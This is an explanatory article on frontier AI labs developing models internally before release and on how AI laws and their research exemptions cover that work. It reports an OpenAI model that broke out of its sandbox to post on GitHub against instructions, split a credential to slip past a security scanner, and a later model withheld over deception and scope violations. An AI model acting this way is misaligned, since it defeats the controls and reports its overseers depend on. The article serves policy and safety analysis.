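# Covert and research-framed AI capability development ahead of regulation

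## The claim and the terms it needs

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, meaning general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. Much of that work happens inside the company, before outsiders can use the result, and during that time few laws reach it. One worry about this arrangement takes the form of a chain with four steps:

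1. A developer builds a risky capability out of public view.
2. A research or safety label lowers the scrutiny that the work receives.
3. The finished capability becomes an established fact, or *fait accompli*: a change that someone makes before others can object, and that they must then accept or pay to reverse.
4. That fact defeats later attempts to regulate the capability.

People who hold this view may mean that developers deliberately use secrecy and research labels to escape rules. They may also mean that the same pattern arises without a plan, because each step has its own ordinary causes. Only the first version needs evidence about motive. Both need the following kinds of evidence.

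| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Built out of view | Dated training records or access logs show that the capability existed while regulators and the public knew nothing of it | The developer told a government body or outside testers before or during the work |
| Labelled as research or safety | Two projects with similar capabilities went through different checks, and the label explains the difference | Projects with the label went through the same checks or stricter ones |
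| Established as a fact | Customers, rivals or the developer's own staff depend on the capability, or copies have spread beyond recall | The developer or a regulator withdrew it at modest cost |
| Proof against later opposition | Legislators who had the votes for a rule dropped it because the capability already existed | Legislators passed the rule after the capability appeared, perhaps because it had appeared |

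The claim about regulation is the hardest to test, since a bill can also fail because of lobbying, cost or fear of foreign competition, and an investigator has to rule these out. The opposite of the claim about labels could even be true, because a team that calls its work safety research may publish test results that a product team would have kept to itself.

The chain also holds only if all four steps are true. If each step had, for illustration, a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Strong proof of a secret project therefore gives little support to the claim that regulation then fails.

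Developers hold most of the evidence on secrecy and labels. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of legal disputes over AI, lists seven advantages that developers and deployers have over anyone who requests evidence from them, including access to the model, records of design decisions, and usage logs. An outsider who finds no sign of a hidden project has therefore learned rather little, though that is no reason to assume one exists.

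### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages a model goes through. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers in computer files, and anyone who obtains the files can copy them.

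In post-training, developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, testing the model between rounds until it meets their specification. Some of the tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help with a cyberattack. Evaluators often run these with the model's safeguards off, because they learn little about what the model can do when it refuses. Developers then combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface and content filters, and deploy the resulting system, which they continue to monitor and update. These stages overlap.

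*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Release means giving anyone outside the developer access through a product, a programming interface or published weights. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the internal period can be temporary or can last for a system's whole life. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. The most capable model in existence may therefore be one that no outsider has used. Staff may use an internal model for legal or personnel work, or for AI R&D automation, which means automating the research and engineering that produces the next models.

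Most product law starts to apply when a product is released. In the European Union, the common product rules cover industrial goods from when a business places them on the Union market until they reach the end user, according to slides from DG GROW (2024), the European Commission's department for industry and the internal market. EDANA, a trade association for the nonwoven-fabrics industry, explains in its guidelines that a business places a product on the market when it first makes the product available there. To do so, the business must transfer the product to someone else after manufacture, for instance by sale, loan or gift.

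Testing a product before it reaches consumers is early enough for most goods, because the main risk falls on the consumer. The testing organisation METR made this point in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. At the point of sale, inspectors also have a finished product to examine and a seller to hold responsible, whereas a model in training keeps changing.

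METR objects that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even if its developer never releases it. Thieves might steal the weights, an employee might misuse the model, or the model might pursue unintended goals while its developer uses it internally. METR therefore considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient. A company can end the risk from internal use by stopping that use, and the risk from public access by closing the interface, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if training stops. METR was arguing from risks it foresaw, and cited no recorded case of an unreleased model harming the public.

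Some legislators have started to regulate AI before its public release. Pistillo reports that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. He considers it unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all, partly because of the Act's clauses on research.

### Covert, undisclosed and research-framed development

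Three hypothetical companies show how much the routes to an unreleased or lightly checked capability can differ. Each has trained a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes programs to exploit them.

The government asks Arden in writing, under a law that requires an answer, whether it has such a model. Arden replies that it does not, although twenty of its engineers use one every day. The false reply proves that this is covert development, which means building a capability while hiding it from people who have a right to know or would act if they knew.

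Brill uses its model to repair its own software and says nothing about it for eight months, until it starts selling access. No law requires Brill to give notice, and nobody asks. This is undisclosed development, which means that a developer builds a capability without announcing it, has no duty to announce it, and has not been shown to have deceived anyone.

Corvo announces its model on the day training ends. It calls the model a research preview and opens it to fifty thousand volunteers, and its review board fills in a two-page research form instead of carrying out the full product review. Corvo has hidden nothing, but it has used research framing, which means describing an activity as research, safety work, testing or a preview, with the result that lighter rules or expectations apply.

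An outsider cannot tell Arden from Brill without seeing Arden's reply to the government. Silence alone therefore supports only the milder description, and Brill may have good reasons for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that developers may withhold information about training data to protect intellectual property, keep a competitive advantage and improve security. METR, which wants more openness, concedes that secrecy about a model gives some protection. It compares disclosing capabilities to disclosing newly found software flaws, which responsible finders do not announce at once. The argument is strong for a model like Brill's, because an early announcement could alert attackers before anyone has repaired the flaws. But secrecy can also hide bad practice, and the safety report gives the example of training on copyrighted or unlicensed data.

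Corvo's "research" label raises a separate problem because it may be honest. The staff may want to learn how defenders would use the model, or a manager may have chosen the word to avoid the long review. In either case, the two-page form misses the same problems, and a thief could copy the same weights. An investigator can establish the label's effect on scrutiny by comparing the two reviews, but establishing intent takes memos or testimony. A penalty for dishonest labels would catch the manager who wanted to avoid review, but an honest team would still fill out only the two-page form.

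Sincere safety work can also create danger. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that developers might create dangerous models to improve their safety methods. They would probably not release such a model, but it could still leak or be stolen.

Stix and colleagues argue that a company that automates the work of its AI researchers could pull away from its competitors, and that companies may then cut back on releases to protect such a lead. This incentive might lead a company to prefer secrecy, but it is limited evidence of intent because it does not show that any company chose secrecy for that reason. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge a significant information gap about how developers use their internal systems.

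### The Collingridge dilemma

The idea that a technology becomes harder to control once it exists is much older than frontier AI. Its best-known statement is in British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but do not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

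Collingridge's own example was the motor car, as Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts. In 1908 people could still have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Now the harms are easy to see, and change is hard because so many other things have grown up around the car. Croy recasts the argument as a formal dilemma:

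- A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive and slow.
- At the early stage, control is impossible.
- At the late stage, control is not feasible.
- So control is either impossible or not feasible.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI and notes that Collingridge did not see it as a reason to give up. He thought prediction was hopeless and looked for decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling list more of his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment, and complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

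Croy replies that correctability costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing cannot tell how much of it is worth buying. He also argues that knowledge comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds historical cases in which societies managed risks despite the dilemma. It finds control easiest where a new technology does harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, and harder where a loose name, such as AI, covers many different activities. It also warns that small technical advances can fall outside rules whose boundaries are poorly drawn.

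The dilemma differs from what legal scholars call the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. A parliament that could legislate overnight would solve the pacing problem but still not know early on what to prohibit.

Private development changes the dilemma because knowledge no longer reaches everyone at the same time. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, observes that in the early stages a technology's consequences may be unknown, or known only to those closely involved in developing it. A frontier developer that tests its model before release may learn that the model can help with a cyberattack while no customer yet depends on it. The developer then knows something of the harm and can still change course easily. The public has neither the knowledge nor,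 in most places, a legal way to step in. If it learns of the capability only at release, the period when change is easy is nearly over. Outsiders can hardly find out by building a similar model, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Private funding weakens another control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that society has found risks from scientific research comparatively easy to govern because public agencies fund much of the research and can attach conditions or pause it. Its examples include work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, which scientists suspended while they assessed the danger. A company that pays for its own training runs has no grant for an agency to restrict or withdraw. But the article acknowledges that public agencies' decisions can also influence privately funded researchers.

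This argument has limits. Developers' tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the world, and no test inside a company can show what a technology will do to employment or politics once millions of people use it, so the developer is nearly as ignorant of those harms as everyone else. Keeping a model private also delays some of the entrenchment that worried Collingridge, because stopping a model that only its maker uses would disrupt few people outside the company. Secrecy therefore makes the dilemma worse mainly for harms that a laboratory test can reveal, and telling a regulator the results early would undo much of that effect.

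### Pre-emptive regulation and federal preemption

One response to the dilemma is pre-emptive regulation, meaning rules that bind before a capability exists or before anyone has shown that it is harmful. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls for governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before development starts. Legislators would have to write such rules when they know least about what they are regulating.

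Federal preemption is the principle in United States law that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Despite the similar name, it differs from preemptive regulation because it determines which government's rule applies and has nothing to do with timing. The two can conflict. If Congress barred the states from regulating frontier models, federal preemption would override California's requirement that developers manage the risks of internal use, which applies before release.

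## How developers build and use models before release

Rules that apply before release would have to cover several kinds of work, because developers run a long series of experiments before they finish a model, and their staff often use it well before customers do.

### Experiments and training runs

Before a developer commits to a large pre-training run, its researchers test ideas on smaller models. They train models of several sizes to check that an improvement still works in larger ones, generate artificial training data, and rehearse the expensive run in what the industry calls derisking runs. Companies also train some models they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

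Most of the computing power, or compute, that developers buy for research and development (R&D) goes to work other than the final training runs that produce released models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. About $500 million of that, or roughly 10%, paid for final training runs, and the rest went to experiments, artificial data and other research.

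To reach the $5 billion, Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. It then estimated the cost of each final training run. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

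The estimate has two other weaknesses. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they relied on projections for the end of the year. The 10% is also a share of spending rather than of calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for more than 10% of the calculations.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

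Later figures for Anthropic divide the spending differently, separating the compute that serves customers from everything else and so grouping final training runs with experiments. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet's figures for the first half of 2025 imply about 52%. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

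Experiments funded by the other 90% of OpenAI's 2024 budget produced knowledge of which methods work, rather than a store of secret models. Many experiments fail, and a small test model may not be able to do much. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor with this knowledge could reproduce a frontier result for a fraction of the original cost. An inspector who examined only final training runs would therefore miss much of the work that makes a capability possible, even if the company hid nothing.

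### Versions without refusal training

A developer saves copies of a model, called snapshots, at various points in training, and may also keep several versions that behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, mentions a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. A helpful-only version lacks the post-training that ordinarily teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it tries to do what the user asks.

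Anthropic used the helpful-only version in some of its evaluations of catastrophic risk. That version would also be very useful to a thief or a malicious employee. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the example of an insider who gets an unrestricted model to organise a large cyberattack.

Developers also run models internally without the monitoring they apply to their public products. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that internal models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He added that the evaluations developers publish may not represent the conditions in which staff used the model (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test during which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face,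 and Anthropic that its models lacked their usual monitoring when they broke into three organisations during tests. These admissions concern tests, so they do not establish how often staff use unprotected models for everyday work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published an unusually precise account of how Mythos Preview moved from training to staff and then to outsiders. Early training results suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour alignment review, for the first time, to look for signs that the model would act against its developers' intentions before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, and staff received an early version on 24 February 2026.

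In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided that general access would help attackers too much. On 7 April, six weeks after staff first received the model, the company published the system card and offered access only to a few partners that maintain important software. The terms restricted these partners to cybersecurity work.

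Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the short review, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so Anthropic's staff and systems were exposed to a less reliable model than its partners received.

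None of this amounts to covert development. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. It also described problems in its own safety process. The model may have been undisclosed for part of the six weeks, but the company then published far more about it than a product launch would have required. However, Anthropic withheld the model from general use voluntarily, and notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety commitments, did not require it to do so.

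### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused staff access to the model because of unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not caught.

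In one incident, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest required entrants to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed that instruction instead. A sandbox, a closed computing environment, was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and posted the result.

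In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model, it split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole credential. The model stated openly that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

OpenAI responded by writing new evaluations based on the incidents and training the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. To check the monitor, staff replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. The company then restored limited access and, several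 weeks later, reported that no serious circumvention had occurred since. OpenAI did not say what share of the misconduct the safeguards caught, and it graded the failures itself, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much safer the model had become.

The pause is evidence that a company can withdraw a capability after people come to depend on it. Transformer reports that an OpenAI employee described the model as "well loved" inside the company and wrote that its removal had slowed internal work. OpenAI had less success recalling what the model had already posted. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other entrants had seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was harmless, but it spread even though OpenAI had never released the model behind it.

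The magazine Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. The public knew by then that the model existed and was good at mathematics, but not that it had escaped a sandbox. The magazine found that no law had required OpenAI to act on the problem. Nothing in the record shows that the company lied about it, so this is a case of non-disclosure.

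### How far ahead internal models are

The time between internal use and release varies widely. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In the summer of 2025, the company had a model that could reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that August that the public would not get it for months. OpenAI had announced the result, so the public knew about the capability but could not yet use the model.

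The gap in months between internal and public models gives a rough estimate of the lead in capability. Suppose the length of task AI models can complete doubles every *d* months, and an internal model is as good as the best public model will be in *g* months. The internal model can then complete tasks 2^(*g*/*d*) times as long as the best public model can now. With a gap of six months and a doubling time of four months, it can complete tasks 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as long.

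The doubling times come from work on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In August 2025, AI Frontiers quoted METR's doubling time as roughly seven months. In January 2026, METR calculated 89 days for models since 2024, and later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute were closer to four months. The table applies all three rates to the gaps that have dates.

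| Case | Gap | Lead at seven months | Lead at four months | Lead at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, to public release | About six months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.2 times |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, GitHub incident to disclosure, still unreleased | At least ten weeks | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Mythos Preview, staff access to partner access | Six weeks | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |

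The 4.2 in the first row is the most striking number but the least realistic, because it combines a waiting time from 2022–23 with a rate of progress from 2024 onwards. The seven-month rate fits GPT-4's period better and gives a lead of 1.8. A short wait can offset fast progress, since six weeks at the 89-day rate gives a lead of 1.4, smaller than GPT-4's at the slower rate. The figure for Mythos Preview covers only the wait until partners had access, and the general public waited longer.

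Both of the faster rates have limitations. METR calculated the 89-day figure before a March 2026 correction that lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the rate for the newest models is partly an extrapolation. The AI Security Institute based its four-month figure on tasks that models complete 80% of the time, rather than half the time, and Anthropic's four-month figure is an estimate of progress in its own industry. The underlying tasks mostly involve software, so neither rate measures skill in biology or persuasion. Danger also does not necessarily increase in proportion to how long a model can work.

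The formula probably also overstates the lead because developers keep improving a model while they hold it back. Staff received an early version of Mythos Preview in February, and partners received a different version in April. But the measured gaps start when a company gave staff access or an incident became visible, and some researchers may have had a usable snapshot earlier.

### Models that help build their successors

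A lead of a few months would matter more if the internal model also sped up work on the next one. Developers report that their models already do much of the coding. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of its internal code, and OpenAI disclosed that the share of compute it devotes to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold within six months, as Transformer reports. Neither figure measures scientific progress. A company can produce much more code without finding better methods, and the hundredfold increase may have started from a very small share.

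Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads" under human supervision. It put the share at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Each company chose its own definition and did its own measuring, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The rise in Anthropic's index is still informative if the company applied the same method throughout, but nobody can compare it with OpenAI's claim.

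Anthropic was more cautious about Mythos Preview, concluding that it did not reach the company's threshold for automated R&D, which is compressing two years of progress into one. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI-accelerated research. The company said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. OpenAI uses a different scale, and GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the "high" level for self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI released the model in November 2026 rather than keeping it for itself, despite its strong ability to help with AI research.

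AI developers have a strong commercial incentive to automate research. Anthropic filed a registration document, or S-1, before selling shares to the public. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic is hardly hiding the plan if it describes it to investors, but they still cannot see how well its internal models perform.

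### Reasons to hold a model back and reasons to sell it

One reason to delay release is safety. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that limited internal use reveals failures while the company can still stop them. Its experience with the long-horizon model supports this argument, because the problems appeared during use and OpenAI fixed at least some of them before giving anyone outside access. If a developer released each model as soon as training ended, its customers would be the ones to discover these problems.

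Delaying a model's release can also protect people outside the company. AI Frontiers describes the time between internal use and release as a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to repair software before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic's partner programme for Mythos Preview follows this reasoning. But the delay gives outsiders little protection if the company cannot keep the model secure, and thieves have a reason to target it because stealing it could gain them months. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

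Limited computing capacity gives developers another reason to delay release. Customers who use a model occupy chips that researchers could use, and Anthropic says in its S-1, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Offering a large new model to everyone would therefore mean serving fewer customers with other models or doing less research.

Developers may also delay release to protect a research lead over rivals, a motive that Stix and colleagues described. AI Frontiers cites a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data and kept for internal use. This reason for waiting should worry regulators most, because keeping a research tool from competitors becomes more valuable as the tool improves, whereas safety testing ends and defenders eventually repair their software. So far, however, developers have continued to sell very capable models.

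AI developers have good financial reasons to release models. Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Costs have also grown, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Tom's Hardware puts the company's future compute contracts at roughly $800 billion, and some of these require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. A company with such obligations has to keep selling access to models that customers want, but it can withhold its best model as long as the ones it sells remain competitive.

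### The 2026 pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

Events at OpenAI in the second half of 2026 show how a company can cancel a release but continue development. In August the company had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the most serious on its scale. It warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. It also announced that, for two weeks, it had paused the part of its training that prepares models for deployment.

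Gioino reports that an agent again escaped its restrictions in September and that OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. This pause covered its most capable models. Days later the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI said it held the model back because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

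Holding back GPT-6.1 kept it from customers, but cancelling a launch does not erase a model's weights or what researchers learned by training it. The training pause did interrupt development, until OpenAI resumed training with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. The version numbers suggest, but do not prove, that it built on the shelved model. InfoCity reports that OpenAI rated the new model "critical" for cyber risk and "high" for self-improvement, and had expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

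OpenAI may well have used the seven weeks to make its models safer, which was its stated purpose. If so, the cancellation worked as a safety measure, but it left the company with a more capable model than before. A longer halt would be harder for one company to sustain while its rivals carried on. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators voluntarily, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry also slows down.

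## Research exemptions in AI law

Whether any AI law applies to a model that its developer has not released depends on a handful of clauses. The European Union's AI Act contains explicit exemptions for research. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and a bill in the United States Congress instead tie many of their duties to "deployment".

### Internal use under the EU AI Act

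The AI Act treats models separately from the systems that developers build around them. It applies to providers that place either on the EU market and to providers that put systems into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". In the May 2026 version of his commentary, Pistillo bases his main argument for covering internal deployment on that phrase. A company that gives its engineers in Dublin an AI research assistant has supplied a system for its own use, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not require outside users.

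The Act also covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. A laboratory in San Francisco could therefore come under the Act by sending the results of its automated research to colleagues in Dublin. If it had no European staff and sent nothing to Europe, the Act would probably not apply to its internal work.

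General-purpose models are harder to bring within the Act. The scope clause mentions "putting into service" only for systems, so a developer could argue that the Act does not cover its model until the model is placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

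Pistillo answers by citing Recital 97, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, which help courts interpret the articles but are not binding. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A developer can hardly avoid this step, because a model needs tools, data and a computer to run code on before it can do research. Pistillo adds that the opposite interpretation would oddly apply the Act to internal systems built on weak, specialised models while exempting those built on the most capable ones.

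He is less sure of a broader argument that "placing on the market" includes any use in the provider's own business. The European Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But this interpretation strains the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

Another sentence of Recital 97, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote, weakens his case. Under it, the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that an automated researcher fits this description, since human researchers could do the same work and no customer uses the model. A regulator could reply that the research produces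 the company's next commercial model, so much would depend on how a court interpreted "essential".

### Scientific and product-oriented research

Even if the Act covers internal deployment in general, two of its clauses exclude research. One of these, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a system into service or places it on the market. On Pistillo's reading, the Act begins to apply at that point, so the exclusion ends when staff start using the system in their work. That point can be hard to identify when staff use a model that is still being developed. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying that it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while late-stage training continued.

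Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption can last for a system's whole life, but Pistillo considers it narrow because of the word "sole". Recital 25 confirms that other systems remain under the Act even when people use them for research. Recital 109 is looser because it exempts people who develop *or* use general-purpose models for scientific research, which could cover a scientist who uses an ordinary commercial model in a laboratory. Pistillo rejects this interpretation because a recital cannot override an article.

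The Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research but defines neither. Pistillo looks for definitions in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance per year. Its definition of product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant or a full-size factory. Pistillo derives two tests from these definitions, one based on the scale of the work and the other on its purpose.

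Under these tests, scientific research would include training a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as a hidden objective, so they can study it. It would also include much of interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. In one interpretability study, OpenAI trained small models with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero so that the remaining connections would be easier to follow. Making better use of a company's chips or repairing weaknesses in its current systems would be product-oriented.

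Pistillo acknowledges that both tests have problems. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific whatever their scale. Purpose is uncertain too, because a company may adopt a new learning method for its products years after its researchers discovered it. The exemption also refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo thinks this wording could exempt a system built only for science even when the model inside it is the company's ordinary commercial one.

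A company that uses a model to improve its next product would struggle to claim the exemption, because its purpose is clearly commercial. The exemption fits safety experiments better. A model built to be deceptive could qualify if its developers only wanted to study deception, although the danger would depend on how well they controlled it.

The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, on 8 July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists changes such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, but no changes to the research exemptions.

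### Deployment in California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 has no general exemption for research. The text enacted in September 2025, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts such a training run, so the law can apply long before the company releases anything. However, the company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

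The definition of "deploy" excludes access that a developer gives a third party primarily to develop or evaluate the model. This lets a developer bring in outside safety testers without first publishing a report, but it also makes the duty to publish depend on the purpose of the access. Corvo, the hypothetical company that opened its "research preview" to fifty thousand volunteers, could claim that it was mainly evaluating its model. That claim would be weak if most of the volunteers simply used the model for their own work.

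Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". RAISE has nearly the same wording, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which describes the law as it stood in January 2026. RAISE applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

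Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely the company integrates it with other software, or how far the company relies on the results. If a company adds a few users every week, there may be no clear day on which extensive use begins. This ambiguity has a limited effect because the word governs only when the company reviews its assessments. The separate duty to manage risks from internal use applies whether or not that use is extensive.

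Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system. The bill defines deployment as releasing a system, or giving access to it, "outside the custody of the developer". A company that runs a model on its own computers for its own staff does not deploy it in this sense and so cannot break the ban, however capable the model is. The company would still have to take part in the programme, but Kwon and Casper argue that officials would have no way to detect a company that stayed silent unless an employee reported it or the model was released.

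### Three gaps

Unclear scope is one of three gaps that Kwon and Casper find in the four frameworks. Another is that the rules are written for products with stable versions. Customers want a version that keeps working the same way, but a company can change an internal system every day. In Kwon and Casper's hypothetical example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it, connects it to new tools and gives it new tasks throughout February. Each change may be too small to require a new assessment, even though the system is far more capable by March.

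California and New York let developers set their own criteria for when a change is large enough to disclose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models ties new assessments to changes in capability rather than a schedule, but there, too, the provider judges whether a change is material.

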